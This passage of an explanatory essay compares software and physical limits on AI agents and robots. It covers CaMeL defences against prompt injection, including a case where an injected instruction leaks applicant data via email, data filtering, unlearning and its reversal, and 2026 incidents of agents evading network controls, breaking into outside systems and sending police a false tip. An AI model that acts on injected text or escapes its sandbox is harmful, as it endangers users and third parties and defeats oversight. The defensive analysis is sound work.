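4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the owner's policies and allows or denies the call.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot send anything. The instruction can spoil the summary but not add a step to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels are there because separating the models does not stop an attacker from manipulating the data in a legitimate tool call.

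Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, one agent read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service. The database also contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's plan did not change, but its message to the sending agent included the summary, which contained the instruction. The sending agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email.

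The team's remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions. The team tested it with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which gave 949 attacks for each model and setting. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
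| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The protection makes agents less useful. Without CaMeL or any attacks, the five models completed an average of 71.7% of the ordinary tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 86.6%. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write its program before it sees any data. The team had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance so that the planner could write code to read it.

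GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but that does not make CaMeL unnecessary. The result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the team points out that stronger attacks tailored to their target have succeeded against every leading model tested. A better reason to trust CaMeL than test results is that hidden instructions never reach the model that makes the plan. The interpreter must be free of serious errors for this to hold, but it does not have to recognise an attack.

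The guarantee also does not prevent every attack. If the plan is to pay the amount stated on an invoice into the account it names, someone who forges an invoice will get the money without changing the plan. CaMeL can block this with a policy that allows payments only to approved suppliers, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such policies. Untrusted data can also determine which of several planned steps the agent takes. A spending cap at the bank is therefore still worth having.

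### Hardware that limits software

CaMeL's interpreter and the bank's server are software too, so an attacker may find a flaw in them. Some limits on software avoid this risk because they are part of the hardware. For example, a one-way data link, or data diode, can consist of an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no program can send anything back through the fibre.

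Because of this limit, the receiver cannot confirm that a message has arrived or ask for a missing part, so the sender may have to transmit everything more than once. If each transmission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lost, the chance of losing both copies of a message sent twice is 1 in 1 million, provided the losses are independent.

The direction of a one-way link determines which hazard it removes. A power station can send measurements out through such a link so that engineers elsewhere can monitor it, while nobody can use the link to send commands in. The link does not keep the measurements secret. A computer that holds confidential documents needs the opposite, a link that lets new files in but nothing out. A prompt injection could still get in with a file and corrupt the computer's work, but it could not send the documents out through the link. An email agent that has to answer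 messages cannot work this way because it needs links in both directions, which would restore the two-way connection.

Switching off a laptop's Wi-Fi in the settings is a software limit, and malicious software may be able to switch it back on. If the laptop has no radio, software cannot make it transmit by Wi-Fi, though someone can still plug in an adapter or carry data away on a memory stick.

A mechanical stop on a robot, such as a steel block that keeps the elbow from straightening, works even if an attacker controls the motors, provided it can withstand the motors at full power and the momentum of the moving arm. Some industrial controllers have a key switch that prevents changes to their program, but only while someone keeps it in the locked position.

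All of these limits are coarse. A data diode cannot let genuine messages through while stopping fraudulent ones, and a mechanical stop also blocks harmless movements in the same range. These limits work best where the machine never needs the ability they remove.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

These limits on access don't help much once a developer has published an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Users can run it on their own computers, give it any tools they like and remove any filter around it. The developer can still try to keep the model from learning certain things in the first place. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, so developers can remove text about a dangerous subject beforehand.

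O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology related to biological weapons. They used questions that stand in for the dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless in themselves. Their filter first checked every pretraining document against a list of technical terms. About 92% contained too few to need further review. A small classifier could then examine the rest and restore the harmless ones.

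The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as the training.

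Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test of what the models knew, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 school and university subjects outside biology. However, the models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the standard tests might miss subtler effects of removing so many documents. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than earlier safeguards withstood.

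### Finer filters and removable modules

Removing whole documents is wasteful if only a few sentences are dangerous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 100 hazardous documents, it would therefore remove 98, along with about 125 harmless ones.

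In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and the effect grew with model size.

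Filtering also works to some extent in models trained on proteins instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Without filtering, larger models predicted the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. With filtering, this improvement was only 36% as large for viral proteins, but 99% as large for other proteins. However, anyone who has the missing sequences can restore the lost performance with about $80 of computing time.

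Most of the loss was in performance on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models also performed best on retroviruses, so they probably had more ability to lose there. On this test, filtering would have done almost nothing for a developer who wanted to remove the model's knowledge of influenza.

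Filters can also miss dangerous text, so some researchers direct dangerous knowledge into a part of the model that they can delete later. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that articles labelled as biology changed only certain parameters, then set those parameters to zero. Knowledge from unlabelled biology text also tended to collect in those parameters, which makes the method less sensitive to labelling errors than filtering. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for a strictly filtered model.

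Roland and colleagues developed a version with several removable modules. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A developer could then supply the virology module only to approved laboratories. Providing five versions this way takes one training run instead of the five needed for filtering. But the modules have to be absent from the copy a user receives. If the developer keeps them all on one server and switches them on for certain customers, the dangerous ability still exists, and an access check has to keep everyone else out.

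### Information supplied at run time

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. An agent with a web search tool could find such abstracts itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person with the same search tool could look up the information without it. That is reasonable for a fact stated in an abstract, but less so for a method scattered across twenty papers that a novice could not follow. The researchers also tried circuit-breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a forbidden subject. It stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the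 model and supplied the text.

The same gap can be useful if the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can keep the knowledge out of the model while giving approved researchers access to a database of sensitive papers. It then has to protect the database, which is a more familiar task than removing knowledge from a model.

### When useful and harmful skills overlap

The main objection to removing dangerous abilities is that they are often useful too. Roland and colleagues point out that knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making biological weapons. Similarly, a programmer who can find security flaws can either fix or exploit them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities such as hacking and whether models could develop dangerous abilities from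 harmless data.

Filtering a topic out of a model's training data can leave much of the capability in place, as Roland and colleagues' own results show. In a preliminary test, they trained small models on children's stories with certain topics removed, such as deadlines. On stories about deadlines, the filtered model still did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. Such stories consist mostly of ordinary English, which the model had learned from the other stories.

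Supporters of filtering can answer that precise knowledge is easier to remove than a general skill. The details of a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or deceptive from almost any novel. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering worked for biology when other teams had mixed results with toxic text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hacking is a difficult case because it depends heavily on general programming skill. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity in one of their modules, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers, not whether it could break into a computer.

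For skills that cannot be separated, designers can remove access. A programming agent needs to understand how databases work, including how to delete one, but it rarely needs the credential for the company's live database. If it works on a copy, its worst command would destroy only the copy. This does not help with a model that attackers can download, because they decide what it can reach. The developer of such a model may have to choose between leaving out a useful skill and not publishing the model.

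## Why limits on software last less long than physical limits

A 30 kg robot walking at 1.4 m/s has about 29 joules of kinetic energy, whatever program it runs. If its motors and gears cannot move it any faster, no later program will raise that figure on level ground. A language model has no such limit. A developer may release one because it failed to break into computers in a test, but the test shows only what the testers could get the model to do with the tools they had at the time. Users may later get more out of the same model, and other developers may release stronger ones.

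### Getting more out of a released model

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The result depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures.

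METR (2026) also compared two systems for running the same tasks. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 minutes in the other, and METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On a larger set of tasks the difference almost disappeared, so a small change of scaffold may not matter much, but a new tool can matter more. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions once they had the relevant abstract, which a search tool could supply.

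Users can also let a model try again. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone who can check the answers can retry a task until the model succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, 50 attempts give it a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. METR runs each task six times, and such a model would fail all six in 74% of cases, so a tester could easily conclude that the model can't do the task. Retrying helps less if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, or if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

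Retrying also gets cheaper. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. At that rate, fifty attempts next year would cost about as much as four do now. The estimate comes from a single test of science questions, with data only since 2023, so prices for other tasks may fall at a different rate.

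### Restoring what developers removed

Further training can restore an ability that a developer deliberately removed, and how much training this takes depends on the method of removal. The cheapest method is unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget something. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested several versions on a model with 7 billion parameters, using questions about hazardous biology. None withstood further training, which restored nearly all of the lost performance within 200 steps. Filtering the knowledge out of the training data from the start worked better in two other studies.

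| How the developer removed the knowledge | How long the removal held | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Nearly all back after 200 steps | *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* |
| Unlearning | Fully back after 50 steps (13 million tokens) | Shilov and colleagues |
| Loose filtering of the training data | Fully back after 325 steps (85 million tokens) | Shilov and colleagues |
| Strict filtering, or deleting a part of the model that held the knowledge | Fully back after 350 steps (92 million tokens) | Shilov and colleagues |
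| Filtering, in a larger model | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps (300 million tokens) | O'Brien and colleagues |

Step counts can't be compared directly across the studies, because each step in Shilov and colleagues' study covered almost nine times as much relevant text as each step in O'Brien and colleagues'. Measured in tokens, filtering held about seven times as long as unlearning in Shilov and colleagues' study, and filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' study held at least three times longer than that. The studies also used different models and subject matter. Even 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text O'Brien and colleagues originally used to train their models. Filtering that holds for that long would probably stop a hobbyist, but a company or government could afford far more training.

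Unlearning probably fails sooner because the knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation that further training typically adds a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. More training can remove the wrapper, sometimes by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on harmless data that doesn't include it. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could therefore undo the protection without noticing.

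Newer unlearning methods may last longer. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed how training updates a model's parameters, then tried to restore the forgotten material by retraining on a tenth of the original text. With every unlearning method it tried, less of the material came back than with ordinary updates. The best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the text. But this was a small amount of retraining, and someone determined to restore an ability would do more.

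A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can reapply the removal if a customer's training weakens it. In the *Gauss-Newton* tests, reapplying it recovered some of the effect with little effort. But this is an active layer, because someone has to remember to do it every time.

### When other models catch up

A limit on one model also loses its value when people can get the same ability elsewhere. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures are approximate because in March METR corrected an error that had affected its measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty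 and colleagues, 2026), published in November.

Suppose a developer judges a model safe because it can only manage tasks that take an expert one hour, while the attack the developer is worried about would take an expert eight. The task length that models can manage would have to double three times to reach eight hours. Even if nobody tampered with the original model, the best models would get there in 19 months if each doubling took 196 days, 11 months if it took 3.6 months, and 9 months if it took 89 days.

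The calculation holds only for the kind of task METR uses, mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. METR says these are "cleaner" than most paid work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, attacks that depend on judgement or on dealing with people would stay out of reach for longer. Break-ins with a clear sign of success are closer to METR's tasks, so METR's faster figures seem a better guide to those.

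How soon an ability becomes available without restrictions depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, updated in October 2026. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even if so, restrictions on closed models would delay unrestricted access to an ability by about a year at most, unless the developers of open models restrict it as well.

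### What a cap on computing power permits

A government could try to slow this progress by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap resembles a physical limit, because a chip can perform only so many operations a second. But the hazard comes from what the model can do, and better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed cap permits the equivalent of g^t times as much computing as it did at first.

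If software becomes three times as efficient each year, it will be 27 times as efficient after three years. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, it will be 216 times as efficient. To keep the same limit on a model's ability, a government that started with a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²³ with threefold growth, or 5 × 10²² with sixfold growth. By comparison, a motor that can push with at most 50 N will still have that limit after three years of better software.

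According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model scores 126 on the index. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scores 148. A cap of 10²⁵ operations set in March 2023 would have ruled out GPT-4 but allowed Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model, less than three years later.

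Both growth rates are uncertain, and after three years the higher one permits eight times as much as the lower. Some improvements also work only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer under a low cap would miss most of that gain. If the cap applied to everyone, developers also couldn't learn from larger models built by others. A strict cap would therefore probably last longer than the simple formula implies, but nobody has measured how much longer.

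### Permissions that pile up

Restricting what an agent can access avoids some of these problems, since a better model still cannot use a password it doesn't have. However, the restriction has to remain in place during daily use. When an agent lacks a permission it needs, a task fails and someone complains the same day, but an extra permission doesn't stop anything from working, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

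Suppose an agent starts with three permissions, gains one a month and never loses any. After three years it has 39, and the number of possible pairs has risen from 3 to 741. This matters because much of the danger comes from combinations, such as being able to read confidential files and send messages to strangers. A company can slow the growth by issuing permissions that expire after 90 days unless somebody renews them, although busy staff may renew everything without looking.

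A limit on software is usually software too, and engineers keep changing it. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of opening a gap, the chance of at least one gap in three years is 79%. A weak agent may miss most gaps, but a stronger agent is more likely to find one while looking for another way to finish its task.

In 2026 this happened at the companies that build the strongest models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* summarises OpenAI's account of a July test in which its agents got around controls on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports three cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and entered real organisations' systems without permission.

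By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its agents. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while practising tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. The police website marked the tip as spam.

OpenAI's agents worked around a barrier, while in Anthropic's tests the barrier was partly missing. Some models had been given a description of a simulation when the network was actually open. As a writer in TechRadar put it, "The instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another." The writer works for a security company, which has an interest in selling better boundaries, but the point is sound. The cases show that specialists can fail to isolate a network properly. However, they are weak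 evidence of how often an agent that sorts invoices would try the same thing, because most of these agents were doing security tests that rewarded them for breaking in.

### Copying a change

One person who removes a safeguard from an open-weight model can share the result for everyone else to download. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and downloads in about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second. If 10,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing the safeguard, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The same odds for 10,000 cyclists trying to remove the speed limit from their electric bicycles would result in about ten faster bicycles.

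Hardware takes longer to change than software. If fitting a faster motor to a delivery robot took three hours, one mechanic would need about three years of full-time work to refit a fleet the size of Serve's, which has about 2,050 robots. The company could raise a software speed limit on the whole fleet overnight.

Copying also helps the people who maintain a limit. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every customer at once, whereas a manufacturer has to recall a dangerous machine and rely on the owners to respond. This is the best argument for software limits, but it no longer applies once someone publishes or steals the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a model once it is available for download.

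### Physical limits that erode

Electric bicycles seem to contradict the claim that physical limits last. In the European Union, an electric bicycle counts as an ordinary bicycle only if its motor stops helping at 25 km/h and has a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts. Some owners remove the speed limit, as do some riders of electric scooters.

However, these owners mostly remove a rule in the motor's controller. The physical limit is the motor's power. With the motor delivering 250 watts and the rider adding 100, the bicycle would reach about 33 km/h on level ground, assuming that it and the rider weigh 105 kg together and the rider sits upright. That is faster than the law allows, but air resistance keeps the bicycle from going much faster.

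The 250 watts refer to continuous power, and some motors can deliver 600 watts for a while. The same bicycle could then reach 43 km/h, with about three times the kinetic energy it has at 25 km/h. Manufacturers provide the extra power because it is useful on hills, but it means that only software keeps the bicycle to the lower speed. Software also keeps the Create 3 robot below its true top speed by default.

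Owners can also weaken a physical limit by adding to the machine. Under the ISO formula, an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper may approach a person's chest at 0.63 m/s, which corresponds to a force of 280 N. If the owner later adds a 10 kg load without reducing the speed, the force rises to about 360 N. A knife in the gripper adds almost no weight but makes the arm far more dangerous.

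Better software can also make an unchanged machine more dangerous by adding hazards that its physical limits don't cover. A 30 kg robot that only follows people around a room can do little harm besides bumping into them. If a new program enables it to cook, it can also leave the gas on. Its kinetic energy is still limited to 29 joules, which restricts the harm from collisions but doesn't prevent a fire.

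### Software limits that last

Some limits made entirely of mathematics or code have held for decades. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer trying a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would be more than 80 years before one could finish the search within a year. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost no work for the user.

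Encryption lasts only if its designers leave enough margin. The American government adopted a standard with a 56-bit key in 1977, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found such a key in under three days. Mathematical progress is also a risk, since a large quantum computer could break several widely used systems that rely on a different kind of problem. A longer key also doesn't help if someone steals it.

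Isolation between programs can also last if engineers prove that it works. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, and later proofs covered how it keeps programs apart. No attacker, however capable, can find a flaw that the proof rules out. But the proof holds only if the processor behaves as described, and in 2018 researchers showed that many processors leak secrets through the timing of their operations. The proof also covers only the checked code, so engineers have to extend it whenever they change the code. This is feasible for seL4, which has fewer than 10,000 lines, but most of the software around an AI agent is too large.

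The simplest way to protect data is not to collect it. A home robot without a camera cannot leak pictures of the bedroom, and an intruder cannot steal audio of a conversation nobody recorded. Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data is different, because the information is still in libraries and someone can add it back. If the robot's owner later fits a camera, the robot could leak new pictures, but none from before the camera was fitted.

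A limit lasts if getting past it takes something that better software cannot supply. A weak robot would need a stronger motor, reading an encrypted file would take the key, and recovering an unrecorded conversation would take a record that does not exist. A model that was too weak for a task at release lacks only skill, which further training, retries and newer models provide. An isolated network is an intermediate case. It holds against any agent if it has no gaps, but if it has one, a more skilful agent is more likely to find it.

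If a company lets an agent pay its bills from a prepaid account holding $3,000, even a better model can't spend more than that until somebody adds money. A company that relies instead on the agent being too unskilled to carry out a fraud has to check whether that is still true of every new model.
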